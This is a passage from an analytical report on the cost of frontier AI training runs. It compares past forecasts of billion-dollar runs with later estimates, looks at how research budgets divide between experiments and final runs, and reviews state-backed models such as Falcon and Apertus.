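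A later version of the paper uses 41 models and again finds that costs grew 2.4 times a year, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Rental prices give nearly the same rate, 2.5 or 2.6 times depending on the version. Assuming that hardware loses value faster or slower hardly changes the rate, because it shifts all the estimates by similar proportions. Excluding models trained on Google's TPUs has a larger effect, raising the rate to about three times a year. The growth rate is therefore more reliable than the cost of any one model, but it partly depends on guesses about what Google pays for its hardware.

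This growth was hard to see at the beginning of 2023, when Epoch AI found that the cost of the largest systems had grown only about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. One reason was AlphaGo Zero, an outlier that also distorts trends in training compute. It cost an estimated $1.5 million in 2017, and no system in the data cost more until Megatron-Turing NLG and PaLM, about four years later. The data also didn't include GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished training in August 2022.

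### Spending more and paying less for each operation

Training compute for the largest models grew more than fourfold a year, much faster than their cost, because a dollar bought more computation each year. The three quantities are related by:

growth in training compute = growth in spending × growth in operations per dollar

Applying this to GPT-3, PaLM and GPT-4 requires costs calculated with the same method. The AI Index provides all three, and *AI Trends in Depth* gives its figure for GPT-3 as $4.3 million.

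| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Rental cost | FLOP per dollar | Cost per petaflop/s-day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | $4.3 million | 7.3 × 10^16 | $1,180 |
| PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 | $12.4 million | 2.0 × 10^17 | $420 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $78.4 million | 2.7 × 10^17 | $320 |

Training GPT-4 took 67 times as much computation as training GPT-3 but cost only 18 times as much, because each dollar bought 3.7 times as many operations. At GPT-3's cost per operation, GPT-4 would have cost about $290 million. Over the 34 months between the two models, training compute grew by a factor of 4.4 a year, spending by 2.8, and operations per dollar by 1.6.

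PaLM took 8 times as much computation as GPT-3 and cost 2.9 times as much, so higher spending and cheaper computation contributed about equally to the increase. GPT-4 took 8.3 times as much computation as PaLM and cost 6.3 times as much, so nearly all of that increase came from OpenAI spending more. Operations per dollar rose by a factor of only 1.3 between the two models, because both developers used chips of about the same generation.

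The price of computation fell by a factor of 3.7 between GPT-3 and GPT-4, probably mostly because chips improved and OpenAI used them more efficiently. A V100 cost about $11,500 and had a top speed of 125 trillion operations per second, while an A100 cost $15,000 and reached 312 trillion, or 1.9 times as many operations per dollar of purchase price. GPT-3's chips sustained only about 20% of their top speed and GPT-4's about 33%, a further factor of 1.6. Together, the two improvements account for a factor of 3.1. The rest may come from rental prices, which rose less than purchase prices.

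Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI gave a simpler version of the split in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024). He said computation grew fourfold a year and efficiency 1.3-fold, so costs roughly tripled each year. That is faster than Cottier and colleagues' 2.4-fold growth but close to their result without TPUs. The 1.3-fold efficiency gain is close to the long-run improvement in chips at a fixed numerical precision. Developers gained more by moving to less precise numbers and to chips with circuits built for such numbers.

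### The forecasts in dollars

Almost two years after GPT-3, the largest known training run was PaLM, which cost about $12 million at rental prices. Heim's highest estimate for it is $23 million. GPT-4 appeared almost three years after GPT-3 and cost around $100 million. The final run cost a little less than that at rental prices, and the whole project probably cost more.

Neither PaLM nor GPT-4 cost close to the $1 billion that Jones had considered plausible for a single project. He had, however, been too pessimistic about prices. His main estimate of $1,000 per petaflop/s-day was three times what GPT-4's computation cost. At GPT-4's price, a run 100 times as large as GPT-3's would have cost about $120 million, so large firms could afford his hundredfold increase even more easily than he had argued. That price was still far above the $25 per petaflop/s-day that he had treated as a lower bound.

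Gwern's estimate was more accurate. He had written that models with trillions of parameters might cost $10–100 million, and the cost of GPT-4's final training run falls within that range by either method. Meyer cites reports, which OpenAI has not confirmed, that GPT-4 has 1 to 1.8 trillion parameters.

Cotra had thought it quite likely that someone would complete a $20 million training run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. PaLM cost more than $20 million only on Heim's highest estimate. GPT-4 cost $78 million, far more than the first amount and slightly less than the second, but it finished training on 8 August 2022, just over 19 months after the first deadline and just over seven months after the second. Cotra used 2020 dollars, so adjusting for inflation would put GPT-4 somewhat further below $80 million.

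Her forecast was much closer than one based on the growth rate OpenAI published in 2018. Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, extended that trend to 2021 and, by Epoch AI's reading of their report, put the cost of the largest run at about $450 million. PaLM, published a few months into 2022, cost less than 3% of that.

In Kokotajlo's scenario, training costs passed $100 million in 2023. He was right about the amount if Altman's figure for GPT-4 is correct. He was also right about the year if the cost is dated to the model's release, though OpenAI had spent most of the money in 2022.

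The superforecasters' median estimate was too low by any of these measures. Between June and October 2022, they predicted that the most expensive AI experiment by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 that August, at an amortised cost of $40 million and a rental cost more than twice their estimate. They could not have known this, since OpenAI did not reveal the model until March 2023.

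## Whether and when a training run cost a billion dollars

By 2024, at least one company had trained a model on hardware worth more than $1 billion, and by 2025 OpenAI had very probably spent more than $1 billion on developing a single model. But nobody has shown that a final training run cost $1 billion, at rental prices or in amortised terms. The highest published estimate with a stated method is about $490 million, for Grok 4. OpenAI may have passed $1 billion with GPT-6 Astra in 2026, judging by reports about the model's chips and by the size of OpenAI's budget.

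| Measure | When it probably passed $1 billion | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware purchase cost | Between mid-2023 and mid-2024 | Size of the cluster for GPT-4.5 | High |
| Development cost | During work on GPT-4.5 in 2024, or on GPT-5 in 2025 | OpenAI's research budget | Fairly high |
| Cloud-rental cost of the final run | Perhaps 2026 | Reported chips and training time of GPT-6 Astra | Low |
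| Amortised cost of the final run | Not established | Grok 4, at half that amount | None |

### What the clusters cost

The hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy. Cottier and colleagues found that this cost grew 2.5-fold a year for frontier models. At that rate, it would have risen from $800 million to $1 billion in about three months, which puts the first billion-dollar cluster in the middle of 2023.

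The first good evidence about an actual cluster comes from the following year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, probably from May to September 2024. It based the range partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona. An A100, Nvidia's previous generation of chip, cost about $30,600 including its share of the server and networking equipment. Even at that price, 40,000 chips would have cost about $1.2 billion, and H100s were more expensive.

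A higher and probably more realistic price comes from the largest data centre that Epoch AI knew of in September 2026, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. It cost about $35 billion, including the building and its power supply, and has the computing power of 700,000 H100s. That is $50,000 per H100 equivalent. At that price, the equipment for GPT-4.5 cost $2–5 billion.

OpenAI owned hardly any chips in 2024 and rented what it needed, so Microsoft, not OpenAI, paid that sum to buy the machines and could use them for other work once the training ended.

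### How OpenAI divided its computing budget

OpenAI's spending in 2024 shows that a final training run can be a small part of the total. According to press reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion that year on computation for training, $1.8 billion on running its models for users, and $1 billion on computation for research. The accounts spread the research cost over "multiple years". Epoch assumed this meant two years, so it put the actual research cost at $2 billion. It added this to the training figure, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates the two, and got a total of about $5 billion for research and development.

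Epoch then estimated the rental cost of the final runs behind the models that OpenAI released or announced between the spring of 2024 and the end of March 2025. This period is later than the budget year because companies release models some months after training them. The final runs cost about $500 million, a tenth of the $5 billion. The rest paid for trial runs, basic research, artificial training data and models that OpenAI never released.

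The guess about accounting hardly matters. The final runs' share would be 8% of a $6 billion total if OpenAI had spread its research costs over three years, and 12% if it had not spread them at all. A more serious weakness is that the budget figures come from documents OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024, so those for the last quarter of that year are projections.

One company in one year could also be an exception. In January 2026 two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and had to disclose what they spent on computation for research. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared those figures with estimates of what the companies' final runs cost. To estimate each cost, Denain and Wu divided the model's training compute by the speed its chips probably sustained to get chip-hours,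 then multiplied by a rental price of $1.50–3.00 per chip-hour.

| Company | Period | Research computation | Final runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | about $480 million | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | about $32 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | about $27 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share is the least certain. About 40% of its total comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the research spending still includes experiments for those models. Z.ai's true share may be lower than 12.3%, since its filing leaves out the cost of research on machines it owned.

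Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the leaders to spend a larger share of their money on final runs, because they can copy methods that others have tested. MiniMax fits that expectation and Z.ai does not, but three companies are too few to test it. Final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

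All three companies spent more on experiments than Cottier and colleagues had allowed for. Their range for GPT-4 and its contemporaries was 1.2 to 4 times the computation of the final run, whereas OpenAI's budget for 2024 was about 10 times the cost of its final runs, Z.ai's 8 times and MiniMax's 4.4 times. Part of the difference arises because a company's whole budget includes research that contributed to no particular model. Cotra had assumed in 2020 that a large project would cost 2 to 10 times as much as its final run, and OpenAI's ratio was at the top of that range.

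### The cost of developing one model

Nobody can say exactly what any one model cost to develop, because a company's research serves several models at once. But two rough methods of estimating the cost of developing GPT-4.5 both give more than $1 billion.

The final training run cost about $390 million at rental prices, as calculated below. Multiplying this by 2.2, Cottier and colleagues' typical allowance for experiments, gives about $860 million for computation. Adding staff costs in the proportions they found for other models would bring the total to $1.2–1.7 billion. With their lowest allowance for experiments, the total would be only about $700–900 million.

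GPT-4.5's cost can also be estimated from OpenAI's budget. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on research computation other than final training runs. If a seventh of that went to developing GPT-4.5, the model's total cost, including its final run, would have reached $1 billion before salaries. A seventh seems a low estimate, because GPT-4.5 was by far the largest model OpenAI trained that year.

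GPT-5 is a clearer case, even though its final run was smaller. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimate in *Can AI companies become profitable?* that OpenAI spent $15 billion on research and development in 2025, including about $5 billion in the four months between releasing o3 in April and GPT-5 in August. They treat the $5 billion as an illustration, because the cost of developing GPT-5 depends on whether one includes earlier work on reasoning models and failed experiments. But even if four fifths of the $5 billion went to other projects, GPT-5 would have cost about $1 billion to develop, and more if work on it began before April.

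### The most expensive final runs

Gemini Ultra was the most expensive model of 2023 at rental prices, at $191 million. The next large step was GPT-4.5. Epoch AI had better evidence about its chips than about its training compute, so it estimated the cost directly:

rental cost = number of chips × days × 24 × price per chip-hour

| Input | Low (10th percentile) | Middle | High (90th percentile) |
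|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
| Days of training | 90 | 122 | 165 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $2.12 | $3.00 |
| Resulting cost | $130 million | $390 million | $1.19 billion |

The low and high figures for each input are Epoch's, and the middle figures are their geometric means. The run cost more than $1 billion only if the number of chips OpenAI used, the time it used them for and the price it paid were all close to the high figures, which is unlikely. If the inputs are independent and log-normally distributed, there is an 80% chance that the run cost between $200 million and $750 million, and only about a 3% chance that it cost more than $1 billion.

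Grok 4's training run is the most expensive in the public record. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours, which comes to about $490 million at $1.90–2.20 an hour. Epoch also estimated the cost by adding the chips' loss in value during the run to the cost of electricity, and again got $490 million. The run used about 310 gigawatt-hours, worth $25–62 million at the prices Epoch assumed.

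Both methods start from the same number of chip-hours, so their agreement does not make the estimate precise. Epoch inferred that number from what was known about Grok 3 and from xAI's vague statements about how much it had increased training. Grok 4 would have cost $1 billion only if xAI had used twice as many chip-hours as Epoch estimates or paid over $4 per chip-hour. Such an error is possible but would be large.

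No later model has a higher published estimate. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the most expensive run in Epoch's database by amortised cost in 2023 dollars. Up to July 2026, the record was in the hundreds of millions, roughly ten times GPT-4's cost. The paper uses Epoch's own estimates, so it doesn't independently confirm them, and the database has costs for only some models.

### Evidence for a billion-dollar run in 2026

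GPT-6 Astra is the strongest candidate for a billion-dollar training run. If the reports of 100,000 Blackwell chips and 90 to 120 days of training are right, the run used 216–288 million chip-hours. It would have cost $1 billion at a rental price of $4.63 per chip-hour if it lasted 90 days, or $3.47 if it lasted 120.

H100s rented for about $2 an hour in 2024, and a Blackwell chip performs about two and a half times as many operations per second at the same precision. If the price per operation had not fallen, a Blackwell would rent for about $5 an hour and Astra's final run would have cost $1.1–1.5 billion. If the price had fallen at the usual rate for two years, a Blackwell would rent for about $2.65 an hour and the run would have cost $570–770 million. The run may therefore have cost somewhat more or somewhat less than $1 billion, and only OpenAI knows which.

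OpenAI's budget supports the higher figures. Epoch AI reports that the company committed to spending about $50 billion on computation in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. If it used about 60% of this for research and development, as Sevilla and colleagues assume it did in 2025, and a tenth of that for final runs, it would have spent about $3 billion on final runs. A single model would need only a third of that to reach $1 billion, so a billion-dollar run in 2026 is likely on these assumptions. But the calculation gives final runs the same share of the research and development budget as in 2024, when that budget was a sixth as large, and actual spending may differ from the commitment.

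Anthropic's accounts are more reliable but less specific. Its IPO prospectus, published in October 2026, puts its spending on computing and infrastructure at $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* subtracts $2.38 billion for serving customers and at most $640 million for free use, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of its models. Anthropic does not disclose how it divides that remainder.

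If final runs took between 9.6% and 22.6% of that spending, the range across OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, Anthropic spent $570 million to $1.34 billion on all its final runs in those six months. A $1 billion run would fit only near the top of the range, and only if Anthropic trained little else. Anthropic's spending has since grown. In November, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* put Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million for all of 2023.

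Jeetu Patel, president of the network equipment maker Cisco, made the boldest public claim. He said that training one frontier model now costs $3–5 billion and that a developer must earn $20–30 billion to recover it, according to 华尔街见闻's *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时*. Patel does not work for an AI developer, his company sells equipment for data centres, and he did not explain how he got the figure. It would be reasonable as a development cost, since OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research in the four months before GPT-5, but it would be at least six times the highest published estimate for a final run.

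| Claim | Who made it | What it covers | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, $490 million | Independent researchers | Final run | Good, but could be off by a factor of two |
| GPT-6 Astra, about $0.6–1.5 billion | Calculation from press reports | Final run | Weak, since the training time has no source |
| Anthropic, at least $5.93 billion in six months | Journalists, from the company's filing | All research, training and internal use | Strong for the total, silent on single runs |
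| $3–5 billion per model | Executive at an equipment supplier | Not stated | Very weak |

### Where a final run begins and ends

These estimates also depend on what one includes in a final run, and newer training methods have made that harder to decide. Denain and Wu count all the computation used in pre-training and post-training a released model. If a company releases a base model and later an adapted version of it, they count the base model's training only once.

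The choice of which training to count hardly mattered for GPT-3, because nearly all the computation went into one pass over a body of text. It matters more for OpenAI's reasoning models. Epoch presumed that OpenAI built o1 and o3 on GPT-4o or its smaller version by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Epoch guessed that this took 1% to 30% as much computation as the base model, and gave a range of 1% to 100% for later updates of GPT-4o. The cost of training o3 could therefore mean the cost of the added training alone, or that plus the full cost of training its base model.

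Reinforcement learning also makes computation a less reliable guide to cost. Much of the work is generating attempted answers, which uses chips less efficiently than reading text. Denain and Wu assumed that chips sustain 15–35% of their top speed in pre-training but only 5–20% in reinforcement learning. At the middle of each range, an operation in reinforcement learning costs about twice as much as one in pre-training, so a model can become much more expensive without a matching rise in training compute.

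Synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model, is even harder to classify. Epoch counts the computation used to produce it as research, outside the final run. But in reinforcement learning, a model also produces text and then learns from it, and that computation counts as part of the run. A developer could therefore exclude hundreds of millions of dollars from a run's cost by generating the text beforehand and storing it.

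Suppose a company spends $400 million on pre-training, $300 million on reinforcement learning, and $350 million on having an older model write exercises for the new one. The final run costs $400 million if only pre-training counts, $700 million by Denain and Wu's definition, and $1.05 billion if the exercises count too.

Sometimes another company bears part of the expense of training a model. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Whatever MiniMax paid for them, its training costs would not include the cost of developing Claude.

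### The trend in amortised cost

In 2024 Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. They began with GPT-4, at $40 million in March 2023, and applied their growth rate of 2.4-fold a year:

years to $1 billion = ln(1,000 ÷ 40) ÷ ln(2.4) = 3.7

That trend reaches $1 billion in November 2026. The uncertainty in the growth rate, 2.0 to 2.9 times a year, puts the date between March 2026 and November 2027. The uncertainty in GPT-4's amortised cost, the starting point, matters more. If it was $160 million, the top of the estimated range, the trend reaches $1 billion in the spring of 2025. If it was $12 million, the date is the spring of 2028.

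On this trend of 2.4-fold growth a year, the most expensive run would have cost about $310 million in July 2025, but xAI spent about $490 million on Grok 4. If costs had kept growing at the same rate from Grok 4's level, they would have reached $1 billion in May 2026.

At rental prices, by contrast, Grok 4 fell below the trend. Training GPT-4 cost $78 million by that measure, and at the previous growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, the cost would have reached about $660 million by July 2025. Grok 4 cost 12 times as much as GPT-4 in amortised terms but only 6 times as much at rental prices. Some of that difference probably comes from method, because Cottier and colleagues lowered GPT-4's amortised cost to account for the age of its chips. Poleg's figure of a tenfold increase since GPT-4 may be exaggerated for the same reason.

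By late 2026, it was still unclear whether the projection was right. It referred to publicly announced models, and the companies most likely to have spent $1 billion on a training run no longer publish the information outsiders would need to check it.

### Scoring Catanzaro and Cotra

Catanzaro thought a company might spend $1 billion on computing time to train one language model within five years, a period that ended between late 2025 and mid-2026. Taken literally, this is a forecast of rental cost, and the largest known run in that period cost only half that much. A secret run may have reached $1 billion, and Astra's training may have begun before the period ended. If "to train" includes the experiments, OpenAI probably spent $1 billion on GPT-4.5 in 2024. The trade article that reported his remark described $1 billion worth of machines, and the value of GPT-4.5's cluster exceeded that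 in the same year.

He said only that a billion-dollar run was possible, and the evidence favours that claim. A run in 2025 cost half a billion dollars, so it is hard to argue that a billion was out of reach, though this does not show that he could have predicted the date.

Cotra's assumption of $1 billion in 2025 is easier to score, because she meant the computing cost of a single run and used rental prices. Grok 4's cost of $490 million is worth about $400 million in the 2020 dollars she used. Her best guess was too high by a factor of about 2.5, and her conservative alternative of $300 million was too low by a quarter. Both figures were close for a forecast made five years ahead, when the most expensive language model had cost perhaps $5–12 million. The purchase cost of the hardware and the cost of development both exceeded $1 billion in 2025, but her forecast covered neither.

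The superforecasters of 2022 did much worse. GPT-4.5's final run, which OpenAI probably finished in September 2024, cost about 11 times their median forecast of $35 million for the end of that year. It also cost more than the roughly $300 million that their growth rate implied for 2050.

Cotra's longer-term forecast was a $100 billion run by 2040. To reach that from Grok 4's level, spending would have to double about every 23 months, much slower than the recent trend of 2.4-fold a year, which would reach it in 2031. Heim has warned that such trends run into limits, because if they continued, the hardware cost of one model would exceed the entire output of the American economy around the mid-2030s (Fortune, 2024). He thought that even spending 1% of that output, Cotra's own ceiling, would require a very capable model to justify it.

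The choice of measure also affects bets. A 2022 bet on AI progress involving the researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu is said to have had a billion-dollar training run as one of its conditions. GPT-4.5's cluster met that condition in 2024 if it referred to the cost of hardware, but if it referred to the cost of renting chips for the final run, no central estimate for a run before 2026 comes close. The cost estimates therefore can't be used to determine who should have won, and a bet with several conditions can be settled by one unrelated to cost.

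### Amodei's forecasts of $1 billion and $10 billion

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar forecast after GPT-4, when much more was known about costs. In an April 2024 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, he said developers were already approaching $1 billion for a single training run, and that the cost would rise to $5–10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Cottier and colleagues took him to mean amortised cost and said his dates were earlier than their trend suggested.

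The best candidate for Amodei's billion-dollar run of 2024 is GPT-4.5, which cost about $390 million. His figure was too high by a factor of about 2.5, or roughly one year of growth at the usual rate. Anthropic's own model of that summer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cost far less. Epoch AI records Amodei's later remark that it cost "a few $10M's" and that no larger or more expensive model was involved in its training.

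His forecast is more accurate if he meant the cost of whole projects. GPT-4.5 probably cost more than $1 billion to develop, and GPT-5 could have cost $5 billion if all of OpenAI's research from the preceding four months is counted toward it. The cost of buying hardware was also in his range by 2026. Astra's 100,000 chips would have cost between $6 billion and $7 billion, assuming a price of $50,000 for an H100's worth of computing, reduced to account for two years of progress.

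A final training run costing $5–10 billion looks very unlikely for 2025. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on infrastructure for all purposes that year, according to Big Technology's *Anthropic's IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith*, and OpenAI spent about $15 billion on all research and development. In 2026 OpenAI could have paid for such a run out of its $50 billion, but the reported size and length of Astra's training suggest it cost at most $1.5 billion.

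Amodei knew what his company and its suppliers were planning, while Jones was writing in 2020 as an outsider without that knowledge. Amodei also had to persuade investors that very large sums were necessary. Both men expected spending to rise faster than it did, but Amodei's forecast for 2024 was only about a year early, while the hundredfold run that Jones expected within months took more than three years to arrive.

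## Training runs paid for by governments

Jones and Gwern both considered in 2020 whether states would pay for very large training runs, but neither predicted that they would. State-backed developers later trained models with more computation than GPT-3. The best documented of these models, Switzerland's Apertus, used about 21 times as much.

### What Jones and Gwern wrote about states

*Are we in an AI overhang?* mentions governments only near the end, in a passage that Jones introduced as "straight-up theorycrafting". If companies trained a model with a thousand times GPT-3's computation and it proved its economic worth, a later model might eventually cost $1 trillion. Jones thought existing markets could not supply that much, so either AI would create companies worth $100 trillion or "nation-states could pick up the torch".

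Jones got the $1 trillion figure by applying the Apollo programme's share of the American economy to the economy of 2020. The figure is roughly right, since Cotra's 3.6% of GDP for Apollo would be about $750 billion in a $21 trillion economy. But Jones used Apollo only to argue that such spending was "possible in principle". He gave no date, and his first condition was not met until February 2025, when Grok 3 passed 1,000 times GPT-3's computation. So the absence of a giant state project before then isn't evidence that he was wrong.

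Gwern was more sceptical, although he considered GPT-3 cheap by government standards. *The Scaling Hypothesis* estimates that a model 100 times larger would cost at most a hundredth as much as the Manhattan Project. But he asked how anyone could seriously discuss a military Manhattan Project for AI when the American armed forces did not even let their developers use TensorFlow or PyTorch, the standard software for training neural networks. He was equally doubtful about civilian projects during the pandemic.

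The United States government already owned a machine that could have done the work. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, identify the leading AI supercomputer of 2019 as Summit, at the Department of Energy's Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It had 27,648 V100s, the chip that OpenAI used for GPT-3, and cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars. If those chips had sustained 20% of their top speed, as GPT-3's did, Summit would have matched GPT-3's training compute in a little over five days:

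3.14 × 10^23 ÷ (27,648 × 125 × 10^12 × 0.20) ≈ 454,000 seconds

A run 100 times as large would have taken about 17 months. If the Department of Energy had started one on the day of Jones's post, it would have finished in early January 2022, just within the 18 months that Jones later called the longest period he could have meant. This estimate is optimistic, because 27,648 chips would have lost more time exchanging results than a smaller cluster does, and Summit's other users would have had to give up the machine completely.

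Gwern recalled a 1998 forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec that explains why this was unlikely. Moravec predicted that supercomputers powerful enough for AI would exist long before AI researchers could use them, because their owners would reserve them for more prestigious work such as physics simulations.

### The models that states paid for

China's state-backed laboratories were the first to follow GPT-3 with models of similar or larger size. *PanGu-α* (2021) describes a Chinese language model with up to 200 billion parameters. Huawei developed it with Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state research institute in Shenzhen, using 2,048 of Huawei's Ascend 910 chips.

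The amount of text limits how much compute PanGu-α's training could have used. The developers collected 1.1 terabytes of Chinese text, or about 370 billion characters at the usual three bytes each. If every character were a separate token, one pass would take 6 × 200 billion × 370 billion operations, or 1.4 times GPT-3's total. Tokens often cover more than one character, which lowers the figure, and stopping before the end of the collection would lower it further. PanGu-α had more parameters than GPT-3, but it was not a large increase in training compute.

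Two months later, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the city government and the science ministry support, released Wu Dao 2.0. The amount of computation used to train it is unknown, though its record parameter count made it look like the start of a state-led race. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (May 2022), Gwern called the samples he had seen from PanGu and Wu Dao generally "underwhelming". He also expected the next two years to show how much of China's research on mixture-of-experts models had been worthless, and according to a later note in the text, much of it was.

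The French state gave BLOOM's developers a grant of computing time on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. An international group of researchers, coordinated by the company Hugging Face, trained the 176-billion-parameter model on 366 billion tokens. That took about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, by the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

Abu Dhabi's government went further in 2023. Its Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion tokens, which took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, 12 times GPT-3's computation and more than PaLM's. The state-funded institute reached this scale only six months after OpenAI revealed GPT-4. It did not own a large enough computer and rented its chips from Amazon.

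Apertus is the clearest case of a public project, because public institutions both trained the model and owned the machine. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, whose Alps computer has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Apertus* that training the 70-billion-parameter version on 15 trillion tokens took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP. Their more detailed count is 7% higher than the 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP given by the simple rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

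The table compares each model with the largest private run that developers had revealed by then.

| State-backed model | Revealed | Whose machine | GPT-3 multiple | Largest private run revealed by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α, China | April 2021 | Chinese cluster of Huawei chips | At most about 1.4 for one pass | GPT-3, 1 |
| Wu Dao 2.0, China | June 2021 | Not established | Unknown | GPT-3, 1 |
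| BLOOM, France | July 2022 | French state | 1.2 | PaLM, 8 |
| Falcon 180B, Abu Dhabi | September 2023 | Amazon | 12 | GPT-4, about 67 |
| Apertus 70B, Switzerland | September 2025 | Swiss state | 21 | Grok 4, about 1,600 |

Private runs were six or seven times as large as BLOOM and between five and six times as large as Falcon, but about 75 times as large as Apertus. The comparison is a little unfair to governments, because these were separate projects in different countries with different aims. Apertus's Swiss developers, for example, wanted to show that they could train a multilingual model entirely on openly available data while honouring website owners' requests to be left out. Still, none of the models in the table with a known multiple came near 100 times GPT-3, a level private developers had passed by July 2024 at the latest.

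The sums were also small. At GPT-4's rental cost per operation, Falcon's final run would have cost about $14 million. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that Apertus took about 6 million chip-hours, not counting failures and downtime. They think repeating the run would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost $12–18 million, less than 4% of the estimate for Grok 4.

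### A second Apertus in 2026

The Swiss developers chose to extend their model instead of starting a larger one. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how they continued training the 70-billion-parameter version on 2 trillion more tokens of text, images and sound. This added about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, 2.7 times as much as GPT-3 used, and brought the model's total to 24 times GPT-3's. The newer version can interpret pictures and speech and read passages four times as long, so the modest addition was meant to add abilities, not to keep up with private developers in scale.

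Its training also illustrates Moravec's point about who gets to use a public supercomputer. Alps serves many scientific projects. For about two weeks in the middle of the work, an unrelated project needed the entire machine, so the Apertus team could train only on nights and weekends. When the team collected images from the web, its requests to blocked sites led internet providers to blacklist an address it shared with other Alps users, and the team had to stop and build better filters.

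The public developer of Apertus 1.5, like MiniMax, needed several times the computation of its main training runs. The main runs for the model's two versions, which have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, took roughly 2 million of the 9 million chip-hours that the supercomputing centre allocated to the whole project. That is about 22%, close to MiniMax's 22.6% share of research spending, although the Swiss figure doesn't count post-training as part of the main runs.

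Alps could support a larger model than Apertus, but not easily one trained with 100 times GPT-3's compute. If each chip ran at the speed the developers consider realistic for the original Apertus run, training would take all 10,752 chips about 160 days. Switzerland would have to close one of the world's ten most powerful supercomputers to all other users during that time. The run would actually take longer, because efficiency falls as more chips work together. The original run reached only 80% of ideal scaling on 4,096 chips.

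### Public and private shares of capacity

Pilz and colleagues collected public information on about 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. They included systems that had at least 1% of the leading system's performance when they opened, and classified each by owner. Public systems belong to governments or universities, and private ones to companies. A mixed category covers systems with owners from both sectors and private projects that got more than 25% of their money from a government.

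| Share of computing performance | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Public | about 60% | about 15% |
| Private | less than 40% | about 80% |

The sample covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The direction is more reliable because governments publish much more about their machines than companies do, so the real private share is probably even higher.

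Governments kept buying supercomputers. The leading public systems' performance grew 1.9-fold a year, while the leading company systems' performance grew 2.7-fold, so the ratio between them doubled about every two years. By March 2025 the fastest known public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had about 13 times the performance of Summit but only 22% of the performance of xAI's Colossus.

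El Capitan is nevertheless fast enough for a training run on a scale that no state is known to have attempted. At 30% of its top speed, it would do 100 times GPT-3's training computation in about four weeks and 330 times in three months. The obstacle is the machine's intended use, because the American government built it mainly to simulate nuclear weapons.

Governments can also train models on chips they don't own. Falcon counts as a state-backed model even though a private company owned the chips, and any government with enough money can rent capacity in the same way. A fall in the share of hardware that states own therefore doesn't show how much computation they could buy.

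### Governments as customers and landlords

Government spending on AI does not always pay for training runs. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The contracts were for developing national security uses of AI, and the companies kept control of their general-purpose models. The full $200 million would have covered less than half the cost of Grok 4's final training run.

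In the same month, the Department of Energy selected four of its sites where private companies could build AI data centres and power plants. One was Oak Ridge, the home of Summit, which had been the leading AI supercomputer in 2019. Oak Ridge was now offering land to firms with machines much larger than Summit.

Jones imagined states taking over when the cost exceeded what private investors could bear, and neither arrangement fits that description. In 2025 investors were still paying, and the government's contribution was much smaller than theirs. Counting every company with a defence contract or a site on public land as state-funded would make most of the leading American runs public, although the government neither chose their size nor paid for most of their computation. Pilz and colleagues' 25% threshold is arbitrary, but some threshold is needed to avoid counting a government as a sponsor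 when it is only a customer.

### Runs that governments may have kept secret

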